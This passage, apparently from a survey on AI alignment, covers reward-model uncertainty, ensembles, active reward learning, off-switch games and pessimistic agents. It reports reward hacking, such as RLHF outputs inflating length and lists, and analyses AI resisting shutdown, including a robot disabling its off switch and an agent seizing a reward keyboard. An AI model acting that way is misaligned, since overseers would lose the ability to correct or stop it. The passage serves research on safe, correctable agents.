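Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that scores three answers 1, 2 and 3 ranks them exactly like one that scores them 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, but the second gives training a very weak signal. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that because of this, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve a language model arbitrarily slowly, while a much less accurate one does better. This makes training inefficient rather than dangerous, but it is another reason not to choose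 a reward model by accuracy alone.

### Ensembles and the errors their members share

If reward models make different mistakes, combining several of them should help. Eisenstein and colleagues tried two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. In the first, the models shared a pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. In the second, each model also had its own pretraining seed.

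Both kinds of ensemble beat a single reward model, and separate pretraining helped more. With the largest models and 64 candidate summaries, the larger judge rated the chosen summary above one from the original language model 85.3% of the time when a single reward model made the choice. When the choice was based on an ensemble's average score, the figure was 87.3% with shared pretraining and 90.0% with separate pretraining. In the RLHF runs with λ at 0.025, a single small reward model led to a score of −0.35, compared with 0.04 for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 1.22 for one with separate pretraining.

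The worst-case rule, which takes the lowest of the five scores, was generally no better than taking the average. With separate pretraining, it lowered the result from 90.0% to 88.3%.

These figures may be too optimistic, because the larger judge was trained on the same human judgements as the models it evaluated. When the researchers used a different language model that was not trained on those judgements, they found more cases where heavy optimization made the answers worse.

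More importantly, some errors were common to every member. The researchers looked for ways in which the trained models' output had become unlike anything people had preferred, and found these:

- **Helpful replies.** About 8% of the responses in the human data were lists, with no difference between preferred and rejected ones. After RLHF with an ensemble, about half of the replies were lists.
- **Reddit summaries.** People slightly preferred longer summaries, and ones that copied more from the post. After RLHF, the summaries were twice as long, and the longest passage they shared with the post had doubled too.
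- **News summaries.** Training for factual accuracy made the summaries shorter and removed many of the numbers. A summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

All the ensemble members had learned a real but slight length preference and extended it far beyond the data. Length is also simple to learn, and networks tend to favour simple features. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty well for close calls between familiar options but underestimates it far from the training data, where the members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

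The members of an ensemble play the same role as the rewards the Lavaland robot sampled from its posterior, so an ensemble can produce caution about long summaries only if at least one member gives them a low score. Five networks with the same design, similar pretraining text and identical human judgements cover few of the ways to extend those judgements. An ensemble that mixed Llama and Gemma would at least score "Love" and "Freedom" differently, but it would still not reveal any assumptions the two share.

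### Reward models that report uncertainty

More recent work tries to make reward models represent their own uncertainty. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several cautious rules are versions of one formula. It replaces the score with

−λ × log(average of exp(−*r* / λ)),

where the average runs over the possible scores *r* for a response. This is the result of planning against an adversary who can shift probability towards low scores, but who pays a cost for moving far from the reward model's own beliefs. When λ is very large, the formula gives the average score. As λ approaches zero, it gives the lowest. If the possible scores follow a bell curve, it gives the average minus the variance divided by 2λ.

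Suppose an ensemble has ten members and λ is 1. Eight members give one response a score of 2, and the other two give it −2. All ten give a second response a score of 2.

| Rule | Two members object | All ten agree |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1.2 | 2 |
| Lowest score | −2 | 2 |
| Hahami and colleagues' formula | −0.46 | 2 |
| Average minus half the variance | −0.22 | 2 |

The cautious rules lower the first response's score but leave the second's unchanged. If all ten members are wrong about the second response in the same way, no choice of rule or λ will help. As Hahami and colleagues put it, the cautious score is only as informative as the posterior behind it.

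Representing uncertainty does not make a system cautious either. The same paper derives a second formula from a standard Bayesian account of RLHF, identical to the first except that both minus signs become plus signs. It gives the first response a score of 1.78, above the average, so it rewards uncertainty. Developers get caution by choosing the version with an adversary. Uncertainty is also hard to use well with a small ensemble, because a variance estimate from five members is typically off by about 71%.

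Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, place tighter limits on how far a language model can shift towards responses whose reward scores are uncertain. Using ten reward scores for each response, they trained 80 copies of GPT-2, a small older language model, with this method and 80 without it. With the method, 5% of copies ended up worse than the original model, compared with 29% without it, while the average reward was about the same.

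Their ten reward models shared a single Gemma network, which the researchers had partly trained and then frozen, and each added its own final layer. Only 20,480 weights differed between them, yet they disagreed considerably about many responses. But if the shared network represents a safe answer and a dangerous one with the same features, every final layer must give the two answers equal scores, and the uncertainty about them will be equal too.

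The method's theory assumes that errors around the true reward average to zero. If every layer overrates flattery by 3 points, the average score for a flattering answer rises by 3 and the variance does not change. In six further experiments, Banerjee and colleagues asked a language model for a range of plausible scores and defined the true reward as the middle of that range. The method reduced risk there too, but this definition ruled out a shared error.

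Another approach is to choose a better prior for the reward model. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) score a response by multiplying how strongly it shows each of many factors by that factor's weight, then adding the results. The strengths and weights can't be negative, and the prior pushes most of them towards zero. Having few active factors is meant to make the model rely less on accidental patterns in the data.

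This worked well on familiar kinds of error. With 40,000 comparisons, accuracy on new comparisons from the same source rose from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 70.3% to 83.6%. On a test in which the worse answers were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Whole ensembles had shared the error of favoring length, so a well-chosen prior can fix something that averaging cannot. The method helped most when data were scarce, as one would expect of a prior. On one benchmark, it was as accurate with 1,000 comparisons as the standard method was with 20,000.

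The same prior could work poorly for unfamiliar dangers. No weight can be negative, so no factor can lower a score. Even if a factor detected a new hazard, the answer would keep all the points it earned for being clear and relevant. The network that detects the factors also comes from an ordinary pretrained language model. Duan and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy and bias, not whether the model becomes less certain about unfamiliar text.

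*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) trains a network to produce a confidence score alongside the usual reward score. The prior treats every probability that a person will prefer response A to response B as equally likely, and a penalty prevents extreme certainty by keeping the network's estimates from moving too far from that prior. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the loss for a single training pair is lowest when the network gives the preferred response a probability of 11/12, or 92%. Ordinary training would push that probability towards 100%.

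Their theorem also gives the best confidence level for a training pair, which is the same for every pair, whatever the two responses contain. The training objective does not specify a level for text unlike the training pairs. The network computes the confidence score from the same internal features as the reward, so the score extrapolates in the same way. If the network wrongly extends a preference for long answers, its confidence score could be just as wrong.

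Evidence can still be added later, because the model can learn from examples placed in its input. Increasing the number of examples from one to 64 raised its accuracy on a standard benchmark from 60.5% to 70.8%. The model also learned from bad examples. When the researchers reversed the labels to favour harmful or dishonest answers, it followed the reversed preference with up to 89% accuracy. Hong, Tang and Wang also show that its choices roughly track the mix of examples it receives, but this doesn't show that it can recognize a situation that no example covers.

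None of these methods reliably becomes less certain where all of its hypotheses share a mistaken assumption, and none of the experiments tests for this directly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest measuring how far a response is from the human data instead of relying on disagreement between models. That should help with plainly strange text, though someone has to decide what counts as far. It might not have caught the lists, because 8% of the responses in the human data were lists. A single list was therefore not unusual, and only the proportion of lists had changed. The researchers found the problem by examining the output themselves, then wrote a search pattern to count the lists.

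## Asking people, and questions they cannot answer

So far the evidence has been fixed, but a system that tracks its uncertainty can also ask people for more and choose the questions. This works well when people know the answer, but they are least likely to know it in situations nobody foresaw.

### Choosing a question

*Active Inverse Reward Design* illustrates the method with a program that books flights for Alice. She likes low prices but would pay $5 extra to avoid a stopover and $3 extra to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts her proxy reward until the program picks the best flight on a training list, a nonstop one for $7. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight, so she forgets to give those a weight. It then buys a cheap overnight flight from the next list.

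Her final proxy reveals only which flight was best. To learn about overnight flights, the program has to ask about flights she would not have chosen. It shows her two reward functions, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the program learns she will pay more to avoid flying overnight.

The program picks the question with the highest *expected information gain*, which is the uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if the true reward were known. Uncertainty is measured in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty.

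Suppose the delivery robot with the 10% prior can ask a person whether to cross the frozen pond, and expects a correct answer 90% of the time. The probability that the person tells it to go round is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, so the answer is uncertain by 0.68 bits. The person's unreliability accounts for 0.47 bits, which leaves 0.21 bits of information about the ice. After a million detours, a question about mud would tell the robot almost nothing, because it already knows the answer. The robot would also learn nothing from a question that the person answers at random, because the answer is uncertain by 1 bit and the randomness accounts for all of it.

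The robot's prior therefore affects which questions it asks. If it gave harmful ice a probability of only 0.1%, the same question would be worth 0.0025 bits, and a robot with a limited number of questions would probably ask about something else. If its prior ruled out harmful ice, it would have no reason to ask about it.

The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks: choosing among 100 flights with 20 features each and crossing a grid with 20 hot or cold objects. The program had a million candidate rewards and could ask 20 questions. Well-chosen questions led to better decisions in new environments than random questions or ordinary inverse reward design did. But a computer supplied the answers, using the same formula for human choice that the program assumed, with the same β.

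Questions could also make the program confidently wrong. When the true reward depended on combinations of features, a program that considered only weighted sums became fairly certain of its answer and still did badly in new environments. The true reward was not among its candidates, as with the colours in Lavaland.

These questions all concerned one training environment. Alice could compare overnight flights because the training list contained some. The paper acknowledges that the program cannot infer the weight of a feature that is missing from the training environment, such as lava in Lavaland.

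### Showing people new environments

Asking about more environments is practical only if each answer takes little effort. In the grid and robot-arm studies in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, writing a separate reward for each environment cut the time by 51% on average and the regret in new environments by 70%. The advantage was largest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features. A designer could therefore deal with ice in an environment that contains little else, if someone thinks to include ice.

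In Panagiotis Liampas's *risk averse batch active inverse reward design* (2023), a robot in a 12 × 12 grid saves the environments it meets during use and asks a person about them in batches. Each question offers the same few reward functions for every environment in the batch, and the person says which one works best in each. The robot then carries its updated posterior into the next batch.

The robot identified the true reward after 10 simulated answers when each batch contained ten environments. With five, it needed 15 or 30 answers, depending on how many questions it asked about each batch. When all the questions concerned one environment, it came close to the best behaviour after about 50 answers but never fully identified the reward.

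Liampas also held some features at zero in the early batches and introduced them later, to imitate unforeseen terrain. The robot then needed about 40 answers. But its candidate rewards apparently had a weight for each of these features from the start, so the experiment did not include a latent hazard. The robot also enters each new environment before anyone has answered a question about it. On the first icy day, its behaviour would depend on its prior and on how cautiously it plans. The cautious planners in the experiment often stayed near the starting point and ignored routes that were safe enough and earned much more, a problem called *blindness to success*.

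*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a way to find difficult environments before anyone deploys the robot. The designer writes a reward for a few environments. The robot then searches a large simulated set for the environment where a new answer from the designer would be most informative, and the designer revises the reward to work there too.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. Fourteen robotics experts from their own university designed rewards over four rounds. Rewards designed for environments the robot proposed led to fewer collisions, stops and other violations than rewards designed for random environments or the most crowded ones.

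Some of the most useful environments looked easy. On a road with only two other cars, the current reward caused a crash. In other cases the car narrowly avoided a collision. These near misses broke none of the seven rules the researchers used to count violations, but the experts rated them as bad driving.

A designer who had never thought of these situations would now see them, but only because they were in the simulated set. He and Dragan say that the method works best if this set includes everything the robot will later meet, and that otherwise the robot may fail in ways nobody anticipated. Designers can add a feature partway through, and the robot then recalculates its posterior from all the earlier rewards. But if none of the earlier environments had ice, the weight on a new ice feature would still start at its prior.

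### When the person is guessing

Liampas points out that real people don't know the true reward either. Someone who knows nothing about ice may still answer a question about it, and the robot may give the answer too much weight.

Suppose the robot with the 10% prior assumes that the person is right 90% of the time, as they were about mud. The person has no idea whether the ice will hold, but tells the robot to cross. By Bayes' rule, the probability of harm falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.81) = 1.2%. The shortcut is now worth 5 − 1.2 = +3.8, so the robot drives onto the pond. If the robot had known that the person was guessing, it would have kept the probability at 10% and gone round.

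So the robot also needs a prior about what people know. Answers about mud can show how reliable someone is about mud, but the robot has to assume how far that reliability extends to ice.

### The off-switch game

A robot's beliefs about what people know also affect whether it has a reason to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, study a robot with a plan whose value to a person is *u*. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but does not know *u*. It has three options:

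- It can disable its off switch and carry out the plan, which is worth *u*.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the plan and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

A person who knows *u* will allow the plan when *u* is positive and stop it when *u* is negative. Waiting is therefore worth max(*u*, 0) in each case, and E[max(*u*, 0)] on average. Without the person, the robot has to make the same choice whatever *u* is, so the best it can get is the larger of E[*u*] and 0. The value of deferring is the difference:

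E[max(*u*, 0)] − max(E[*u*], 0).

This is never negative, because max(*u*, 0) is always at least *u* and at least 0. It is positive if the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

Suppose *u* is 10 with probability 90% and −50 with probability 10%. Acting immediately is worth 9 − 5 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the person allows the good plans and stops the bad ones. Waiting is therefore worth 5 more than acting immediately, and that 5 is the average loss the person prevents.

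If the person's answer is independent of *u*, the robot learns nothing from it. The plan is still worth 4 on average after either answer, so the answer is worth 0 and the robot acts on its prior. If the person decides by tossing a coin and the robot has to obey, waiting is worth only 2, so the robot does better by disabling the switch.

Most people fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose the person stops a fraction *k* of the bad plans and a fraction *f* of the good ones. Compared with acting immediately, obeying the person saves 0.1 × 50 × *k* and loses 0.9 × 10 × *f*, a net gain of 5*k* − 9*f*.

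| Person | Bad plans stopped | Good plans stopped | Gain from obeying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows *u* | 100% | 0% | +5.0 |
| Is right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | +3.6 |
| Misses half the dangers, never objects needlessly | 50% | 0% | +2.5 |
| Allows everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Is right 60% of the time | 60% | 40% | −0.6 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | −2.0 |
| Stops everything | 100% | 100% | −4.0 |

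A person can be quite ignorant and still be worth obeying, as the third row shows. But the robot should not treat their approval as proof that a plan is safe. If they miss half the dangers, a plan they allow still has a 5.3% chance of being bad, and a robot that assumes they miss none will put that chance at zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about *u* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

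gain from waiting = σ² × *S* − |μ| × *C*.

*C* is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. *S* is the average rate at which the person's willingness to allow the plan rises with *u*, and it is zero if their choice does not depend on *u*. More uncertainty therefore gives the robot more reason to wait, but only if the person's choices depend on what is good for them. A driverless car taking a toddler to nursery has little uncertainty and a poorly informed passenger, so it should not let the toddler switch it off.

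Making the robot as uncertain as possible would also make it less useful. In the calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more plans to choose from.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) models a robot that may know things the person does not. Even if the person is perfectly rational, the best joint strategy sometimes has the robot avoid being switched off. For example, a robot that has measured the ice on a pond and found it thick might do better to cross without waiting for someone who can see only that the pond is frozen and would stop it. Surprisingly, letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. Deferring less is good for the person if the robot's measurement and reward model are both right, but dangerous if either is wrong.

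*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. The paper asks whether designers could use what they know about people to choose priors that favour deferring.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that this kind of deference will not last. Rohin Shah summarizes the argument, known as the *problem of fully updated deference*, in a newsletter about Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. A robot that defers because it expects to learn something has less reason to defer as it learns more. Eventually, further evidence will not change its estimates. It will then maximize the average of the reward functions it still considers possible, just as if someone had given it that average as a fixed goal. If the average is wrong, the robot has the same reasons to stop people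 from switching it off as any robot with a fixed goal.

A capable robot might not wait until then. In the example above, obeying a person who is right 90% of the time is worth 4 + 3.6 = 7.6. If the robot could disable its switch, learn *u* by watching people and then decide, it would get 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's decision is the only source of information about *u* in their game, and that a robot with other sources might prefer to disable the switch first.

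Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but is unsure what that colour is. It could have every reason to ask people about colours and still never ask whether they wanted the paperclips.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, analyzes a case in which the error is a programmer's mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an older name for the kind of model the off-switch game uses.) The robot can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50.

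In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot use 2 + 52θ instead. It therefore values the risky option at 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes that option whatever the person recommends and whatever it learns about θ. With probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, the result is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the person has no strategy that can bring the average above zero.

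An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot sees no reason to obey it. Carey tries several repairs:

- **Building in obedience.** The person can ask for the safe option and shut down any robot that ignores the request, which is worth 0.9 on average. This fails if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works.
- **A large reward for shutting down.** The robot now accepts shutdown, but it also shuts down when nothing is wrong, so it is useless.
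- **A reward equal to what shutdown would cost the robot.** This works if avoiding the switch costs the robot a little, and fails if avoiding it brings a small benefit.

Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same problems as the sign error. An off switch is for when everything else has failed, so Carey wants it to depend on one small part that engineers can verify, rather than on the whole prior and reward model being right.

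Shah accepts that a robot with wrong beliefs may resist shutdown but thinks the objections prove less than they seem to. If the robot's beliefs are right, by the time it has nothing left to learn it will know that people want to stay alive and be happy, and maximizing its average reward should go well. A robot that disables its switch while still uncertain also has a reason to keep learning. It might do nothing except watch people until it works out why they wanted to stop it, which Shah considers undesirable but hardly catastrophic. He thinks the objections are worrying if nobody can write down even a reasonable prior over rewards, but he calls that quite a strong claim.

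According to Shah, Russell's reply is that a robot should never give any hypothesis a probability of zero. The robot could start with simple candidate rewards and add more complex ones whenever the existing candidates explain the data badly. Shah is concerned that the computation may not be feasible, and finds it unclear how the method would handle preferences that change over time.

A person's objection at the edge of the frozen pond could reveal that a candidate ice weight was missing, which the robot's autumn data could never do. Suppose the robot with the 4% prior thinks that people would switch it off there 90% of the time if the ice were harmful and 10% of the time if it were not. When someone reaches for the switch, the probability of harm rises from 4% to 27%, the shortcut's value falls to 5 − 27 = −22, and the robot has good reason to stop.

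That reasoning fails if the robot's prior rules out harmful ice, because the robot will then treat the objection as a mistake. It also fails if the robot believes that people know nothing about ice, because the probability then stays at 4% and crossing still looks worth 1 point. Much of the dispute is therefore about how likely designers are to correctly specify both the list of candidate rewards and the robot's beliefs about what people know. Shah's reply is reasonable if they get both right. Carey's case for a separate safeguard is stronger in unfamiliar situations, where designers are least able to check either.

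Some recent work no longer relies on uncertainty alone to make an AI defer to people. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers environments in which an agent can shut down or tamper with its own reward. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every such environment. It proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, so that no gain in the task reward can outweigh a loss in the safety rewards. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also rejects ordinary expected-utility planning, because a robot that plans this way must get around a shutdown instruction whenever doing so has a higher expected utility.

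### Assistance games with more goals

In an *assistance game*, a person and a machine act in the same environment and share a reward that only the person knows. The off-switch game is a very small example. In larger ones, the person can communicate through ordinary actions, and the machine's prior affects whether it interprets them as the person intended.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are in place and two remain. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose the person wants A, but the robot initially assigns a 70% probability to B.

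If the person puts a block on top, that rules out A. Suppose they put one at the side instead, and the robot assumes they are simply building. Someone who wanted A would always make this move, and someone who wanted B would make it half the time. The probability of A therefore rises from 30% to only 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) = 46%, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. Whenever the prior on B is above 2/3, the person has no move that would get them A.

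The proposed solution is for the robot to assume that the person chooses moves partly to inform it. Someone who wanted B could have made that clear by building on top, so a block at the side must mean A. The person can then get either shape whatever the robot's prior, as long as that prior gives both shapes some probability. The proof assumes that every goal has its own signal and that signalling has no downside for the person.

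The new robot also does better if people choose their moves this way. If people who want B still start at the side half the time, the new robot builds the wrong shape for 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of people, assuming its prior matches what people want. The old robot always builds B and is wrong for 30%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the new robot is still preferable because people have more control over what it does. Someone who learns the convention can correct the new robot but not the old one.

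*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant for a much larger game. A person builds a house in a version of the block-building video game Minecraft, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. The game has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the house and the person's next actions, and it learned to plan with these predictions.

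With a simulated builder, the assistant placed about 26% of the house and saved the builder around 65 actions out of 245. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person removed one block, it removed the other extra blocks.

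The assistant's prior came from the same collection of houses as the test houses. The results therefore show that an assistant can work out which of a vast number of fairly familiar goals a person has, but not whether it can work out a goal unlike any in training. The assistant also needed a realistic model of people, which the researchers based on 18 recorded sessions with five builders. Models built on the assumption that people would build as efficiently as possible predicted real actions poorly.

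Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, so that they have a reason to ask clarifying questions. A large set of task descriptions would serve as the prior, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed the task. The assistant could then practise asking questions on a huge scale. But for a task unlike any that real users have discussed, the simulated user's answers would depend on how that model generalizes from its training.

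## The pessimistic agent and its mentor

A robot can also ask a person to take over, and the person doesn't have to describe what they want. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that plans for the worst case and hands over to a human mentor when the mentor might do better. Cohen and Hutter proved that, under certain assumptions, the agent will probably never be the first to cause a disaster, even one its designers never thought of.

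### How the agent decides

The agent is uncertain about *world-models*. A world-model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will get after any sequence of actions, so it covers both how the world works and what earns reward. Rewards run from 0 to 1. The agent starts with a prior over world-models, updates it with Bayes' rule, and does the following at each step:

1. It ranks the models by posterior probability and takes them from the top until their total passes a threshold, β.
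2. It uses worst-case planning across those models to choose a plan.
3. It either follows that plan or lets the mentor choose the next action.

Suppose the delivery robot reaches the frozen pond with three world-models.

| World-model | Probability | Value of crossing | Value of going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm ice | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Slippery ice | 0.08 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Breaking ice | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |

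With β at 0.95, the robot includes only "firm ice" and "slippery ice", which total 0.98. Crossing is worth at least 0.7 under both, so the robot crosses. With β at 0.99, it has to include "breaking ice" as well. The worst case for crossing is then 0, so the robot goes around.

The prior matters as much as the threshold. The autumn data fit all three models equally well, so the probabilities in the table are still the ones the designer chose. If the designer had given breaking ice 0.06 and slippery ice 0.04, the robot would go round even with β at 0.95, because "breaking ice" would rank second. In general, the models the agent ignores have a combined probability below 1 − β. So if the models that predict disaster have a combined probability of at least 1 − β, the agent must consider at least one of them. If they have less, whether it considers any depends on how they rank.

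To decide whether to hand over to the mentor, the agent draws at random one world-model from its posterior and one model of the mentor's behavior. It calculates what the mentor would earn if both were true, and hands over if this is more than its own worst-case value plus a random positive amount. Suppose the robot with β at 0.99 draws "firm ice" and a mentor who would cross. The mentor would earn 0.8, which is 0.2 more than the robot's worst-case value of 0.6. If the random amount is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the robot has a 10% chance of handing over. The agent also hands over whenever its best plan has a worst-case value of 0.

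The mentor therefore does most of the exploring. If the mentor drives across and the ice holds, "breaking ice" becomes improbable and the robot will cross by itself next time.

### What the theorems guarantee

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent hands control to the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and heads earns twice as much as tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

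The main safety theorem is about events that have never happened. For an event *E*, the probability that the agent never causes *E* for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (*c* × *w*).

Here *w* is the prior probability of the true world-model. *c* compares it with a "doom" model, which makes the same predictions until *E* happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If *E* happens, it will probably be because the mentor did it. So if the mentor would never cause a particular catastrophe, the agent probably won't either. Nobody has to define the catastrophe or be able to recognize it.

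The proof relies on the doom model and the true model predicting the data equally well until *E* happens, which keeps the ratio between their probabilities at *c*. The same fact caused the trouble with the ice weight. If β is high enough to include the doom model, any plan that causes *E* has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent will choose another plan or hand over to the mentor. The untestable doom model therefore keeps this agent safe, although such a hypothesis is dangerous when a planner averages over it or ignores it.

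The required β can be very close to 1. Suppose the true model has a prior probability of 1%, and the doom model is a thousandth as likely as the true one. To be 99% sure of avoiding *E*, the designer needs a β of 0.9999999. With β at 0.99, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that *w* becomes much larger if the mentor acts for a while first and the resulting posterior is used as the new prior. Even if *w* rose almost to 1, the designer would still need a β of 0.99999, because demonstrations in which *E* never happens don't change *c*.

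### What the theorems assume

The most important assumption is realizability, which means that the true world-model is among the agent's candidates. The performance results also require the mentor's policy to be among the agent's models of the mentor. If the true world-model is missing, *w* is zero and the safety theorem gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter suggest using a set broad enough to make the assumption harmless, such as all the world-models a computer could approximate. But nobody can compute a posterior over a set like that. A practical system would need a much smaller set, which might leave out the true world-model.

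The set must also contain the doom models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model within some limit on computing time and memory, so the guarantee covers every event that a program can detect within a related limit. This lets the agent avoid dangers nobody listed, but it also leads the agent to treat harmless events as possible dangers. A model in which all reward ends when the robot passes a red door is as much a doom model as one about ice. The guarantee depends on whether an event has a precedent, regardless of whether the event is good or bad, so the mentor may have to set a precedent for each useful new thing.

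Cohen and Hutter give no guarantee about how quickly the agent reaches the mentor's level. In a forum post about the work, Cohen wrote that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, and is almost certainly less likely to outperform the mentor, though he had not tried to prove this. He didn't know how useful the agent would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. A lower level of pessimism, β, is enough to make the agent avoid simpler events, because models in which those events lead to doom have higher priors. Cohen also thought every practical approximation of the agent might lose the safety results.

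He does expect moderate pessimism to help in some cases. Suppose an agent has two explanations of its reward: it depends on how satisfied its operators are, or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that gives enough weight to the keyboard explanation has a reason to seize the keyboard. A pessimistic agent that considers both explanations will expect seizing it to upset the operators and therefore earn little reward in the worst case. Both explanations must rank high enough for the agent to consider them, but neither has to be as improbable as a typical doom model. The paper calls this argument informal and leaves it unsettled.

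### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Cohen and Hutter's performance theorem compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent is now. A robot at the bottom of the pond passes this test, because the mentor couldn't earn any reward from there either. The safety theorem has to rule out the fall into the pond separately.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a stricter comparison in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They start the agent and the mentor in the same place, let each act alone, and compare their total rewards. They illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing else can't tell which is which, and trying one to find out could leave it with low reward forever.

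Their agent asks the mentor and applies the answer to similar situations. This requires an assumption they call *local generalization*, which is that an action the mentor took safely in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the agent is in state *s* but copies what the mentor did in state *s′*, the probability of avoiding disaster differs from what it would be with the mentor's action in *s* by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two states.

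At each step, an ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action. The agent looks for a past state, similar enough to the current one, in which the mentor chose that same action when asked. If it finds one, it takes the action. Otherwise, it asks the mentor what to do. It also asks at random times to keep learning. The agent never sees its reward, and the mentor doesn't have to be optimal.

Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and the share of steps on which it asks both fall towards zero. Earlier guarantees required a finite number of states, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. This guarantee covers infinitely many states, but progress can be very slow. If *n* numbers describe a state, the number of questions over *T* steps grows roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constant factors, a million steps would need about 32,000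 questions if *n* is 1, and over 500,000 if *n* is 10. Starting from a set of recorded examples could reduce the number of questions considerably.

The agent's measure of similarity plays much the same role as a prior over world-models, which the agent doesn't need. Suppose the delivery robot describes a place by its slope and slipperiness. A frozen pond then counts as very similar to an icy path that the mentor once drove along, and the robot crosses without asking. If the description included the depth of water underneath, the two places would count as very different and the robot would ask. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good description should not treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as similar.

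The agent doesn't have to know the whole description or the value of *L*, but it needs exact distances to the states it has asked about. The paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one is still an open problem. The proof also assumes that the agent can observe the state completely and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class.

### Learning which action is cautious

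*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an agent can learn for itself which action is the careful one. The researchers trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits. It earned 1 point for naming the digit correctly and nothing for a wrong answer. Besides the ten digit answers, it could choose an eleventh action, which the researchers thought of as asking for help and which always earned 0.25 points. They did not program the agent to treat this action as safe.

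The researchers trained 2,000 neural networks to predict the rewards, each from a different random start. To find a policy, they repeatedly drew *N* of these networks and improved the policy's average score on the *k* networks that gave it the lowest scores. The most cautious setting, with *k* at 1 and *N* at 20, is close to worst-case planning. They then showed the agent pictures of clothes and letters.

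| Agent | Asks for help on clothes | Asks for help on letters |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts a single network | about 2% | about 1% |
| Most cautious, one policy for all images | 29% | 6% |
| Most cautious, separate policy for each image | 89% | 68% |

The most cautious agents asked for help with familiar digits less than 2% of the time. The letters they answered without help were usually ones that look like digits, such as *o*, *s* and *l*.

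The large gap between the last two rows resembles the difference between whole-trajectory and per-step planning in Lavaland. When one policy must cover all the images, the procedure picks the networks that are most pessimistic on average, but these may be quite optimistic about a particular boot.

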